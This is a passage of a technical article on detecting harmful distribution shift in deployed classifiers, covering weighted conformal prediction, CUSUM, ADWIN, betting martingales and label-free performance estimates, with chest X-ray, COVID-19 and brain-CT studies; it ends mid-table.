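If the shift is a pure covariate shift, developers can correct the threshold without new labels. Weighted conformal prediction, which *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) introduced, gives each calibration example x the same weight w(x) as importance weighting does, its frequency in the deployment data divided by its frequency in the source data. The new threshold is the smallest value q for which the following holds:

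Σᵢ w(xᵢ) 1[sᵢ ≤ q] / (Σᵢ w(xᵢ) + w(x)) ≥ 1 − α

Here sᵢ is the score of calibration example i, and x is the new input. If all the weights are equal, this gives the ordinary threshold.

If half of the calibration patients but only a fifth of the new ones are under 60, matching the new age mix gives each older calibration patient a weight of 1.6 and each younger one 0.4. If the ordinary sets cover 95 percent of younger patients and 85 percent of older ones, scores above the old threshold now make up 13 percent of the total weight instead of 10. The threshold has to rise to keep coverage at 90 percent, which makes the sets larger. A shift towards easier inputs has the opposite effect, as *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains.

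As a safeguard, the denominator includes the new input's own weight. If 1,000 calibration examples have a total weight of 1,000 and the new input has a weight above about 111, the calibration examples make up less than 90% of the combined weight, so the threshold becomes infinite and the set contains every label. The safeguard works only if the weight is right. *KMM-CP* (2026) notes that the guarantee does not extend to inputs that could never occur in the calibration data.

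Unequal weights also reduce the amount of useful data. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) describes a rule of thumb for the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw². In the age example, 1,000 calibration patients give an effective sample size of about 735, so coverage will vary more from one calibration set to another. The problem is worse when a few inputs have very large weights. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example with a weight of about 21 in one small region and 0.99 elsewhere. That region would supply roughly one in 100 deployment inputs but only one in 2,000 calibration examples.

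For images, developers have to estimate the weights, often by training a second classifier to tell source inputs from deployment inputs and converting its predicted odds into weights. The guarantee for known weights does not automatically apply to estimated ones, and even good estimates correct only for covariate shift. *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification* reports on a pancreatic cancer classifier applied to another group of patients with a coverage target of 95 percent. Actual coverage was 84.7 percent both with and without weighting.

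Weighting can even reduce coverage. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, applied weights based on the inputs to artificial data with a pure prevalence shift. In one test with 60 classes and a 90 percent target, weighting lowered coverage for the worst class from 88.7 to 79.9 percent. Setting a separate threshold for each class from the source data gave 89.2 percent. Such thresholds remain valid under prevalence shift because the inputs typical of each class do not change.

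### What unlimited unlabelled data cannot supply

To choose the right correction, a developer must know how the labels have changed. Han and colleagues prove that, if the probability of each label given the input may have changed in any way, no method without deployment labels can always achieve 90 percent coverage for every class with sets no larger than necessary. This holds even if the developer has labelled source data and as many unlabelled deployment inputs as desired.

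The argument compares two situations that cannot be told apart without labels. Suppose 10 of every 100 new X-rays show obvious pneumonia, and another 20 show a faint haze for which the classifier gives pneumonia a low probability. At one hospital the haze is harmless, and at another it always means pneumonia. The images have the same distribution at both hospitals, so a method that doesn't use labels must give the same result for both.

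At the second hospital, 30 of every 100 patients have pneumonia, so 90 percent coverage requires the pneumonia label in at least 27 of their prediction sets. Even if the sets for all 10 obvious cases include it, the sets for at least 17 of the 20 hazy cases must too. At the first hospital, the same method adds the label to hazy images just as often, but there it is always wrong, which makes the average set at least 0.17 labels larger than necessary. Collecting more unlabelled X-rays would give a more precise estimate of how common the haze is, but would not show whether it indicates pneumonia.

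The proof does not rule out label-free methods that assume covariate shift, prevalence shift or some other link between the source and deployment data, but the developer needs a reason to believe the assumption. In tests on real shifts, using a separate source threshold for each class gave widely varying results. When a classifier moved from clip art to photographs of household objects, a single threshold gave 98.1 percent coverage overall but only 19.2 percent for the worst class. Separate thresholds raised worst-class coverage to 86.4 percent. When a system for recognising human actions moved to another sensor, at least one class had almost no coverage with either method. Overall coverage there was about 50 percent with a single threshold, and the mean set size was 0.72, which means that many sets were empty, a warning sign.

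With labelled deployment data, developers can calibrate again. *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* (2026) used 1,000 labelled images from an external dataset and reached 90.2 percent coverage on another 1,000, with a 90 percent target. Han and colleagues calculated how many labels a developer needs for a stricter goal, in which every class has a valid threshold within ε of the ideal one. The total grows in proportion to:

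K log K / ε²

K is the number of classes. Halving the allowed error ε therefore requires about four times as many labels.

The method sorts the labelled scores in each class and chooses a threshold high enough to allow for sampling error. If a class has too few labels, its threshold is infinite and every set includes that class. For 90 percent coverage in all classes with 95 percent confidence, the method needs at least 46 labels per class for three classes, and 74 for 60 classes. Sets remain large near this minimum. In the 60-class action task, sets built with 79 labels per class were 4.4 times as large as those from ordinary recalibration, and sets built with 149 were 2.3 times as large.

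Labels are harder to collect for rare classes. If 5 percent of the hospital's X-rays show fluid, radiologists would have to label about 920 images to find 46 examples.

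## How do per-input scores become a continuous alarm?

A hospital that uses a model every day must repeatedly decide whether the latest scores justify an alarm. Tests designed for one batch, such as D3M's, do not correct for this repetition. If a test has a 5 percent false-alarm rate and the hospital runs it on 52 independent weekly batches, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year when nothing changes is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93 percent.

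The hospital could divide the 5 percent among the 52 tests, giving each a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 percent. The risk for the whole year then stays below 5 percent, but each test needs a larger change to raise an alarm. A slight fall in confidence that lasts ten weeks may never pass the stricter weekly threshold, although the ten weeks together would be convincing. Retesting all the accumulated data every week would use this combined evidence, but the tests would overlap. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) points out that a simple correction that ignores this overlap is too conservative.

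### Windows, CUSUM and ADWIN

The simplest continuous monitor averages a signal over the most recent inputs. Suppose the signal is uncertainty (one minus the model's confidence), with a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.15 on source X-rays. The monitor sounds an alarm when the recent average is three standard errors above 0.10. The threshold is then 0.145 for a window of 100 images and 0.1225 for 400.

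If a new machine raises average uncertainty to 0.25, the short window passes its threshold after about 30 new images. The long window takes about 60, because old images still fill most of it. But if the machine raises the average only to 0.13, the long window, once it holds 400 new images, is above its threshold 84 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for the short window with 100. The best window length therefore depends on the size of the change, which isn't known in advance.

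CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, has no fixed window. It adds up the amounts by which the signal exceeds its usual level:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + uₜ − μ₀ − k)

Here uₜ is the uncertainty of image t, μ₀ is the source average and k is a small allowance for ordinary variation. The sum starts at zero, and the monitor sounds an alarm when the sum passes a threshold h. With k = 0.015, the sum tends to drift down by 0.015 per image in normal conditions, so it keeps returning to zero. If average uncertainty rises to 0.13, the sum drifts up by 0.015 per image.

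The choice of h sets the balance between false alarms and detection delay. For bell-shaped data, a standard approximation gives these averages:

| Threshold h | Images until a false alarm | Images needed to detect a rise to 0.13 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | about 3,000 | about 160 |
| 6 | about 190,000 | about 360 |

At 100 images a day, the higher threshold reduces false alarms from one a month to one every five years but adds two days to the detection delay. Real uncertainty values are skewed, so a developer would have to check these figures by resampling source data.

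ADWIN (adaptive windowing), which Bifet and Gavaldà published in 2007, adjusts the length of its window to the data. As each value arrives, ADWIN splits the window into an older and a newer part at many different points and compares their averages. If any two averages differ by more than a limit, ADWIN reports a change and drops the older part. For values between 0 and 1, the basic limit is:

limit = √[ln(4n/δ) / (2m)], where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

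The two parts contain n₀ and n₁ values, n is their total, and δ sets the sensitivity. With δ = 0.002, the averages must differ by 0.17 if each part has 500 values, but only by 0.06 if each has 5,000. Common versions also use the variance and can detect smaller differences.

The parameter δ limits the chance of a false alarm at each step, not over a year, so ADWIN does not fully solve the problem of repeated tests. In practice, the false alarm rate is much lower than δ.

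### Dropout uncertainty as the signal

Developers usually apply ADWIN to a model's errors, which requires labels. In *Detecting Concept Drift With Neural Network Model Uncertainty*, Baier, Schlör and colleagues (2021) replaced the errors with uncertainty from Monte Carlo dropout. For classification, they measured uncertainty as the entropy of the average prediction over 50 runs. When ADWIN reported a change, they obtained labels for the most recent inputs, equal to 1 percent of the stream, and retrained the model.

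The first experiments used two artificial datasets with known change times. Some changes were harmful because they affected the correct answers, while others affected only the inputs. The uncertainty alarm detected every harmful change and gave no false alarms. Its average delay was 133 inputs on one dataset and 247 on the other. A test that checked each input feature for change was faster, at 66 and 50 inputs, but it gave 17 and 11 false alarms.

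However, the researchers had tuned both detectors on a stretch of data that included one change, and a hospital would rarely have such an example before release.

On ten real datasets, nobody knew exactly when the changes happened, so the researchers compared how well the models predicted after retraining. They measured classification by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guesses. These are some of the results:

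| Task | Never retrained | Retrained at equal intervals | Retrained after uncertainty alarms | ADWIN with true errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Electricity prices | 0.139 | 0.362 | 0.436 | 0.471 |
| Network attacks | 0.663 | 0.873 | 0.964 | 0.984 |
| Gas sensors | 0.255 | 0.469 | 0.484 | 0.480 |
| Insects, gradual warming | 0.052 | 0.211 | 0.242 | 0.251 |

The two middle columns use the same number of retrainings, so the difference between them comes from timing. Timing mattered for electricity prices and network attacks, but for the gas sensors nearly all the benefit came from retraining itself, not from its timing. On all ten datasets, the uncertainty alarm did at least as well as the other schedules with the same number of retrainings. These results do not show how many alarms coincided with a real loss in performance.

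Baier and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a change in the labels if the inputs stay the same. But it responds to a significant fall in uncertainty as well as a rise, as *Autoregressive based Drift Detection Method* (2022) notes. Detecting a fall could have helped with the supply-chain models Lee studied, whose entropy fell as their prediction sets became less reliable.

### Betting that something has changed

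CUSUM controls how often false alarms occur on average. A test martingale limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, which is a stronger guarantee. It first converts each score into a p-value. If the score is uncertainty, an image's p-value is roughly the share of source images that are at least as uncertain. If the data have not changed, the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

An imaginary bettor then stakes one unit of money on the p-values being small. Each p-value p multiplies the stake by 1.5 − p, so after t images the stake is:

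Mₜ = (1.5 − p₁) × (1.5 − p₂) × … × (1.5 − pₜ)

A p-value of 0.1 multiplies the stake by 1.4, and a p-value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. If the p-values are spread evenly, the average multiplier is exactly 1, so the game is fair. If every new image has a p-value of 0.1, the stake is 79 after 13 images and 111 after 14.

Ville's inequality, from 1939, limits how often a fair game can produce such a gain:

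P(the stake ever reaches c times its starting value) ≤ 1/c

To see why, suppose the bettor stops as soon as the stake reaches 100. The game is fair, so the average stake cannot exceed the starting value of 1. If more than 1 percent of games reached 100, those games alone would bring the average above 1. A hospital that sounds an alarm when the stake reaches 100 therefore has at most a 1 percent chance of ever getting a false alarm, however often it checks.

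Weaker evidence takes longer to accumulate. If the new p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, the stake typically reaches 100 after about 21 images. If they are spread evenly between 0 and 0.9, it takes about 280 images.

With a fixed bet, the stake also tends to shrink in quiet periods. The multiplier averages 1, but only because a few large gains balance many losses, so the typical stake falls by about 4 percent per image. After 100 ordinary images it is about 0.01, and a run of p-values of 0.1 would then take 28 images to raise it to 100, instead of 14 from a starting stake of 1. After 1,000 ordinary images, it would take about 150.

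One remedy is to vary the bet. *WATCH* splits the stake between betting on small p-values, betting on large ones and not betting, and moves money between these options over time. Money that isn't bet keeps its value.

Another remedy, the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, in effect places a new bet of one unit at every image and adds up what all the bets are now worth. If the alarm threshold is 20,000, the average time to a false alarm is at least 20,000 images. A run of p-values of 0.1 would then trigger an alarm within 26 images, however long the quiet period before it. However, the guarantee against false alarms is weaker. At 100 images a day, 20,000 images take only 200 days, so the hospital should expect some false alarms over the years.

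In both cases, a false alarm means an alarm when the data have not changed. Suppose the hospital starts to see younger patients, on whom the X-ray classifier is more confident and more accurate. The p-values become larger, and the winnings of a bettor who backs large p-values will eventually pass any threshold. Ville's inequality does not limit the chance of this alarm, because the data have changed. A guarantee of at most 1 percent false alarms would hold even if every harmless change set off an alarm, so it does not mean that 99 percent of alarms signal a rise in error.

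### Bets on entropy

*Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching* (Bar, Shaer and Romano, 2024) applies this kind of bet to a classifier's entropy. For each new image, its monitor computes u, the share of source images with lower entropy, and multiplies the stake by 1 + ε(u − 0.5). The monitor learns ε, which can range from −2 to 2, from earlier images only. A positive ε is a bet that entropy has risen.

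The false-alarm guarantee assumes that the developer knows the exact distribution of source entropies. But the developer has to estimate it from held-out source images, and even a small error can add up over many images. With 1,000 source images, the average of u would typically differ from 0.5 by about 0.009 even on unchanged data. A bettor using the best ε could use that difference to reach a stake of 100 after roughly 9,000 images.

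The bet also responds only to the average of u. If uncertainty rose on half the images and fell on the other half, the average could stay at 0.5 and the monitor would miss the change.

The monitor is also part of a method for test-time adaptation, in which a deployed model updates itself on unlabelled inputs. The method adjusts the model until its entropies on new images resemble those on source images. On severely corrupted ImageNet photographs, it raised a vision transformer's average accuracy from 51.7 to 67.4 percent, compared with 64.1 percent for the best earlier method. A ResNet improved from 31.4 to 38.9 percent. The monitor also detected very mild corruption, such as a slight change in brightness.

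Successful matching makes the alarm less informative. In one experiment, the adapted ResNet's entropies nearly matched the source entropies, so the bettor could gain little new evidence. But the ResNet was still wrong on about 61 percent of severely corrupted images. A hospital using such a system should not take a lack of new evidence as a sign that accuracy has recovered.

Bar and colleagues also acknowledge that prevalence shift alone could trigger their monitor, because a new mix of classes can change the average entropy.

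### Tracking the error itself

Podkopaev and Ramdas designed an alarm for harmful shifts only, and it requires true labels. Their test starts by assuming that the model's average error since release exceeds its source error by no more than a chosen tolerance. Later work, such as *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026), also defines a harmful shift as an excessive rise in this running average.

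Suppose the X-ray classifier was wrong on 10 percent of 1,000 validation images. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on sampling error, gives 97.5 percent confidence that its true error rate on the source population is at most 14.3 percent. Adding a tolerance of five percentage points gives an alarm threshold of 19.3 percent. As labels arrive, the monitor updates a lower limit on the average error since release. These limits form a confidence sequence, which means they are all correct at once with a chosen probability. The monitor sounds an alarm when the lower limit passes 19.3 percent.

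The chance of ever getting a false alarm is at most the sum of the two error probabilities, here 2.5 percent for the source limit plus whatever the developer allows for the confidence sequence. The proof requires independent cases and a loss with a limited range, but it allows any kind of shift. Because the monitor uses the true errors, it can detect concept shift, and a harmless change of scanner will trigger it only by chance.

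Good early performance can hide a later decline, because the average covers the model's whole history. If the classifier is wrong on 10 percent of its first 10,000 images and on 30 percent after that, the average error reaches 19.3 percent only after almost 8,700 more images. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a separate test at every time point, so that some tests use only recent cases. The guarantee then covers the average time to a false alarm, as with the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) analyses a version in which the expected detection delay is shorter when the loss rises more.

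The method also works when labels arrive late or for only some cases, but late labels delay the alarm further. With the 14-day mortality model, for example, a hospital would have to wait the full 14 days to confirm that a prediction of death was wrong.

### Replacing the labels with a predictor of error

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) adapted this approach for use without labels. They train a second model on labelled source data to predict the first model's error on each input. They then choose a threshold so that inputs with predicted errors above it tend to have high actual errors. In use, the monitor flags the inputs above the threshold and tracks their share.

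Some flags will be on correct predictions, so the method subtracts the share of such flags found on source data:

lower limit on error = share flagged now − share flagged but correct on source data

The researchers note that another score related to error could replace the second model, so this example uses confidence. In the earlier X-ray example of average thresholded confidence (ATC), 4 percent of the validation images were classified correctly but fell below the threshold, and 22 percent of the new images fell below it. ATC therefore estimated the error at 22 percent, while the lower limit here is 22 − 4 = 18 percent, before allowing for sampling error.

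The limit is valid if the share of inputs that are flagged but correct has not risen since release. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, use a similar limit with the model's own uncertainty as the signal, and they need a weaker condition:

flagged but correct now ≤ flagged but correct on source data + unflagged but wrong now

This allows extra flags on correct predictions as long as the monitor misses enough mistakes to balance them. The table shows three invented sets of 1,000 new images. Each set has 220 flags, so a monitor without labels would give the same limit of 18 percent for all three.

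| New images | Flagged, correct | Flagged, wrong | Unflagged, wrong | True error | Amoukou's condition | Schirmer's condition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear loss | 40 | 180 | 40 | 22% | holds | holds |
| Loss with more doubt | 70 | 150 | 70 | 22% | fails | holds |
| Harmless blur | 180 | 40 | 60 | 10% | fails | fails |

The harmless blur lowers the classifier's confidence without causing more mistakes, so the 18 percent limit is wrong. After enough blurred images, the monitor could raise a false alarm if the hospital had set a small tolerance.

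For classification error, Schirmer's condition is almost the same as the conclusion. The true error equals the flagged share, minus the flags on correct predictions, plus the unflagged mistakes. So, apart from a scaling factor in the paper's formula, the condition holds exactly when the true error is at or above the lower limit. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that an operator would need labels to check the condition. Unlike the guarantee for a bet on entropy, this one concerns real performance loss, but it depends on a link between uncertainty and error that may not hold when the data change.

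### How well the predicted errors worked

Amoukou and colleagues tested their method on four datasets of tabular records, including house prices and bicycle rentals. They removed most examples of certain groups from the training data and gradually reintroduced them later. The second model predicted errors poorly, explaining only about 10 to 26 percent of their variance, but the method still detected 83 percent of harmful shifts, and 11 percent of its alarms were false. When the researchers tracked the average predicted error instead of the flagged share, the method detected 67 percent of harmful shifts, and 41 percent of its alarms were false.

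These figures count a shift as harmful if the same kind of test, run on the true errors, would have raised an alarm. The researchers also used a more sensitive version of their test that compares only the mistakes it flags. This version's guarantee does not cover the total error, because flagged mistakes can increase while unflagged ones decrease.

A harder test used United States census data, with models that predicted whether a person earned over $50,000. The researchers trained one model per state on 2014 data and tested it on other states and on years up to 2018. The alarm caught 48 percent of harmful shifts, and 1.9 percent of its alarms were false. On average, it sounded about 430 cases after the change. Tracking the average predicted error caught 1 percent of harmful shifts. Any rise in error, however small, counted as harmful, which probably explains some of the misses.

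Schirmer and colleagues tested an alarm on models that were updating themselves through test-time adaptation. They allowed a 20 percent chance of ever raising a false alarm and tolerated a five-point rise in error. On ImageNet photographs with heavy noise, the alarm sounded in fewer than 25 steps with every adaptation method they tried. It did not sound on clean photographs or on a series of satellite images where error rose steadily but stayed within the tolerance.

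The monitor also detected the failure of a model that the researchers had updated so aggressively that it began to put every image in the same class. The alarm sounded soon afterwards, even though it relied on the broken model's own confidence. After each update, the monitor runs the new model on 1,000 labelled source images and chooses a new uncertainty threshold. This accounts for changes in the model's general level of confidence, but the operator must keep the labelled images for as long as the model is in use.

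The researchers then checked their condition by comparing the outputs with true labels. The condition held most of the time with adapted models, but it failed throughout the test with a fixed model under heavy noise. They explain that their procedure does not change the threshold if the model does not change. This is a serious limitation for hospitals, since many deployed medical models stay fixed between releases.

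Uncertainty was also a poor signal for methods that adapt only a network's last layer. It gave a lower limit so far below the true error that the alarm failed under severe shifts. The distance from an image's features to the nearest class centre gave a limit closer to the true error, but a developer would need labelled examples of a shift to find out that distance works better.

### WATCH and the cause of an alarm

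*WATCH* uses test martingales to separate changes a model can adapt to from those it can't. Its main martingale requires the true answer for each case. It calculates a p-value from how badly that answer fits the model's prediction, using the same kind of score as conformal prediction sets. When the inputs change, it reweights the source cases as weighted conformal prediction does. It guarantees a limit on false alarms as long as any change is a pure covariate shift and the weights are correct.

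A separate martingale, which needs no labels, uses each input's distance from its nearest neighbours to detect a change in the inputs and determine when the reweighting begins. If both martingales grow large, the cause is probably a covariate shift too extreme for reweighting to correct. A concept shift is the likely cause if only the main martingale grows large.

The researchers tested this on medical expenditure records, using a mild shift in the inputs that did not make the model's prediction intervals less reliable. An ordinary martingale raised an alarm anyway, while the reweighted one adapted and stayed silent. They also compared detection delays for harmful concept shifts, with a 1 percent limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm:

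| Data | WATCH, average delay in cases | Podkopaev and Ramdas, average delay in cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medical expenditure | 116 | 537 |
| Bicycle rentals | 190 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 |

This advantage probably arises partly because the *WATCH* martingale can grow on any change that the weights do not explain, whereas the test by Podkopaev and Ramdas must establish that the prediction intervals miss the true answer more often.

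The theorem in the first four versions of the paper needed a correction because it omitted a condition, which is that each new case may depend on which cases came before it but not on their order. The fifth version gives an example with three observations in which the original theorem is false. The researchers state that the condition always holds for the shifts that WATCH monitors in practice, so the experimental results remain valid.

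Without labels, a hospital could run only the martingale computed from the inputs. In the expenditure records, that martingale grew large under the harmless shift and stayed low under the harmful concept shift.

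## How well have these alarms worked in medical imaging?

Most tests of label-free alarms in medical imaging are retrospective. Researchers run a model on stored images, hide the diagnoses doctors eventually made from the alarm, and then use those diagnoses to check whether it sounded at the right times. Some tests also alter the images or the mix of patients to simulate a shift. These tests can measure how well an alarm follows real errors, but not how doctors would respond to it.

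### Recall and precision on chest X-rays

Accuracy can hide the failures that matter most in medicine. If 5 percent of patients have a collapsed lung, a classifier that never predicts one is still right 95 percent of the time. Doctors also need to know the classifier's recall, which is the share of ill patients it detects, and its positive predictive value (PPV, also called precision), which is the share of its positive predictions that are correct.

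Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues (2025), in *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts*, extended average thresholded confidence (ATC) and difference of confidences (DoC) to estimate these measures. Their method estimates the confusion matrix, which counts true positives (TP), false positives (FP), true negatives (TN) and false negatives (FN). A hospital already knows how many positive predictions (n₊) and negative predictions (n₋) its classifier has made. It also needs estimates of the PPV and of the negative predictive value (NPV), the share of negative predictions that are correct:

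TP = n₊ × PPV and FP = n₊ − TP

TN = n₋ × NPV and FN = n₋ − TN

Suppose 200 of 1,000 predictions are positive, with an estimated PPV of 70 percent and NPV of 95 percent. The classifier then has about 140 true positives, 60 false positives, 760 true negatives and 40 false negatives. Its estimated accuracy is 90 percent, but its estimated recall is 78 percent (140/180).

The simplest estimate of PPV is the average confidence of the positive predictions. The confusion-matrix version of ATC (CM-ATC) uses a separate threshold for each kind of prediction, as Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues did to estimate accuracy:

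PPV = share of new positive predictions with confidence above t₊

NPV = share of new negative predictions with confidence above t₋

As in ordinary ATC, the developer sets the thresholds so that these formulas give the true values on validation data. The confusion-matrix version of DoC (CM-DoC) corrects the two kinds of prediction separately:

PPV = PPV_S − (C_S⁺ − C_D⁺)

PPV_S is the PPV on validation data, and C_S⁺ and C_D⁺ are the average confidences of positive predictions on validation and deployment data. The formula for NPV is the same but uses negative predictions.

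Flühmann and colleagues used three public collections with almost 500,000 chest X-rays in total. They trained three classifiers on each collection, one each for fluid around the lung, an enlarged heart and a collapsed lung. They tested each classifier on held-out images from its own collection and on the other two collections, and checked the estimates against the labels.

Averaged over five methods, the error in estimated accuracy was 0.7 points on familiar data and about 5 points on the other collections. On familiar data, average confidence was off by 2.4 points and the other four methods by less than half a point each. The table shows the mean absolute errors on the other collections, in percentage points. The plain versions of ATC and DoC use the original formulas with recall, precision or AUROC in place of accuracy.

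| Method | Accuracy | Recall | Precision | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average confidence | 6.4 | 12.4 | 47.6 | 7.9 |
| ATC | 6.4 | 16.0 | 23.6 | 5.2 |
| CM-ATC | 2.8 | 10.5 | 14.8 | 7.4 |
| DoC | 6.8 | 14.6 | 19.2 | 6.4 |
| CM-DoC | 3.6 | 18.8 | 15.5 | 12.2 |

CM-ATC's accuracy estimates had less than half the error of plain ATC's, but its precision estimates were still off by about 15 points. A hospital could not use them to tell whether 60 or 75 percent of a model's positive predictions were correct.

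Estimates of precision based on average confidence were off by 47 points even on familiar data, although the accuracy estimates looked good. This can happen when positive predictions are rare. If 5 percent of predictions are positive, a 47-point error in precision changes the accuracy estimate by only 2.4 points. A monitor that estimates accuracy reliably may therefore be useless for judging positive predictions.

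Some of the error on other collections may come from the labels. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* that public chest X-ray collections differ in how they were labelled. If two collections label the same image differently, the change between them is partly a concept shift.

Flühmann and colleagues also simulated a covariate shift by adding two white bars to the sides of some images. In the training data, the presence or absence of the bars matched the diagnosis 80 percent of the time, so the classifier learned to rely on them. As the researchers reduced this share in the test data, every estimate fell along with performance but stayed too high. ATC's estimate was the most accurate for this real network, but it was not exactly right, as it had been for this kind of change in the artificial problem that Garg and colleagues analysed.

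### When a disease becomes more or less common

To simulate prevalence shift, the researchers drew sets of 1,000 test images in which the share of patients with fluid around the lung ranged from 5 to 95 percent, compared with 38 percent originally. ATC, DoC and their confusion-matrix versions were accurate when the share was near 38 percent and became less accurate as it moved away.

For example, suppose 400 of 1,000 source patients have fluid around the lung, and the classifier is right on 80 percent of ill patients and 80 percent of healthy ones. It makes 320 true positive predictions and 120 false ones, so its PPV is 73 percent. CM-ATC must set t₊ so that 320 of these 440 predictions lie above it. Say these are 260 true positives and 60 false positives.

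Now only 50 of 1,000 patients are ill. The classifier is still right on 80 percent of each group, so it produces 40 true positives and 190 false positives, for a PPV of 17 percent. Ill and healthy patients each look the same as before, so about 81 percent of the true positives and half of the false positives still lie above the threshold. These are 55 percent of all positive predictions, so CM-ATC estimates the PPV at 55 percent. The estimate would be 17 percent only if the threshold separated true from false positives perfectly.

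The error also affects the recall estimate. If half of the false negatives also lie above t₋ on source data, CM-ATC estimates a recall of about 65 percent after the shift, although the true recall is still 80 percent. In the experiment, plain ATC and DoC did better than the confusion-matrix versions on measures that prevalence does not affect, such as recall. Their estimates probably changed little, which was correct for recall but wrong for precision. The confusion-matrix versions did better on precision but still had large errors.

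If a hospital knows that only the prevalence has changed, it doesn't need confidence to estimate PPV. It can use the old recall, the old specificity (the share of healthy patients whom the classifier correctly clears) and the new prevalence π:

PPV = recall × π / [recall × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)]

In the example, this gives the correct 17 percent. The hospital would need an estimate of the new prevalence and reason to believe nothing else had changed. Flühmann and colleagues recommend running performance estimates alongside methods that detect a shift and identify its type.

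### The arrival of COVID-19

COVID-19 suddenly changed the mix of chest X-rays at hospitals. Hazy patches in both lungs, previously uncommon, appeared in many patients, while people with other illnesses came to hospital less often. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) tested whether an alarm would have detected this change. They ran 239,235 chest X-rays, taken between 2016 and 2020 at a three-site hospital system in Ontario, through a classifier for 14 findings.

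Their main alarm combined two descriptions of each image: the classifier's 14 outputs and a list of 512 numbers from a separate network. Each check compared 500 images from one 30-day period with 500 from a later one and left a 30-day gap between the periods. When there were too few patients, the researchers lengthened the periods. The alarm measured the difference between the two sets with a statistical test called maximum mean discrepancy, then shuffled images between the sets many times to find out how often a difference that large would arise by chance.

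The alarm detected the start and end of the first wave, with a delay. But the classifier's AUROC, averaged over the findings, hardly changed. The alarm therefore detected a real change in the inputs, but by this measure it was a false alarm for performance loss.

However, the measure could have missed a real problem. COVID-19 was not one of the 14 findings, so failing to recognise it would not directly count as an error. Software extracted the labels from the radiologists' reports, and it could have become less accurate as the reports changed. The AUROC also does not measure changes in calibration. Radiologists could see the change in their patients without the alarm, so the experiment does not show that the alarm would have given the hospital any new information.

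The researchers also simulated changes in the patient mix, comparing sets of 4,000 images. The combined alarm detected a 5 percent increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but needed a 30 percent increase to detect more patients aged 65 or over. They could not explain the difference, and they worry that such an alarm might protect some groups of patients better than others. The alarm detected a 40 percent increase in men when the sets had 4,000 images, but when they had 500, it missed every increase in men that the researchers tried. A small hospital might need months to collect 4,000 chest X-rays.

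When the researchers changed the share of patients from each of two hospital sites, the averaged performance measures changed by less than 3 percent, but results for individual findings changed more. A hospital with labels should therefore check each finding separately, although results for rare findings will be noisy.

Kore and colleagues argue that a drift alarm is useful even when measured performance is stable, because it can show that an audit has become unrepresentative. Suppose a classifier is right on 92 percent of men and 80 percent of women, and a hospital checks 90 men and ten women each month because that was once its patient mix. The audit gives an accuracy of about 91 percent. If nine-tenths of the patients are now women, the true accuracy is about 81 percent, but the audit will still give about 91 percent until staff change the sample.

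Badea and colleagues showed more directly how an alarm can respond to a change that has no effect on the predictions. They used two public chest X-ray classifiers, each of which computes 1,024 features and turns them into logits with a linear formula:

z = Wh + b

Here h is the list of features, and W and b are fixed numbers from training. If a change δ in the features satisfies Wδ = 0, then W(h + δ) + b equals the original z, so the predictions stay the same. For the five findings in the study, the features could change in 1,019 independent directions without affecting any of the five logits.

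In six tests, the team moved the features in directions that left every output of the classifier unchanged. An alarm based on a 64-number summary of the features sounded in all six, while an alarm based on the five logits sounded in none.

They then altered real X-rays in 30 ways, including blur, rotation and changes in brightness. The feature alarm sounded for 97 percent of these changes and the logit alarm for 52 percent. They also tested how well each signal predicted the rise in the Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted probabilities and true outcomes. The change in average predicted probability predicted this rise best, while the feature signals did no better than always predicting the average rise seen in training. But one feature signal was the best predictor of a fall in AUROC, so the right signal depends on which kind of performance loss a hospital wants to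 detect.

The shifts were simulated, and both classifiers had an average AUROC below 0.75, the study's minimum for quality. The researchers therefore limit their claims to what the alarms measure and do not claim that any is ready for hospital use.

### A second opinion on brain scans

A radiologist needs to know whether to trust the prediction for an individual patient, and a shift in the whole batch does little to show that. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) presents an alarm for commercial products whose workings a hospital can't inspect. The alarm, called an ensembled monitoring model, uses five networks that detect bleeding in the brain on CT scans and counts how many of them agree with the product.

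The Stanford team released a preprint in May 2025 and published the article in *npj Digital Medicine* that October, as Stanford Medicine's *New AI Monitoring Method Helps Convey When to Trust AI Predictions* announced. According to the preprint, the team trained the five networks on 18,370 public scans and tested them on 2,919 scans from its own institution, 45 percent of which showed a haemorrhage. In the main test, the team monitored an FDA-cleared product.

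| | Product correct | Product wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All five networks agreed with the product | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 |

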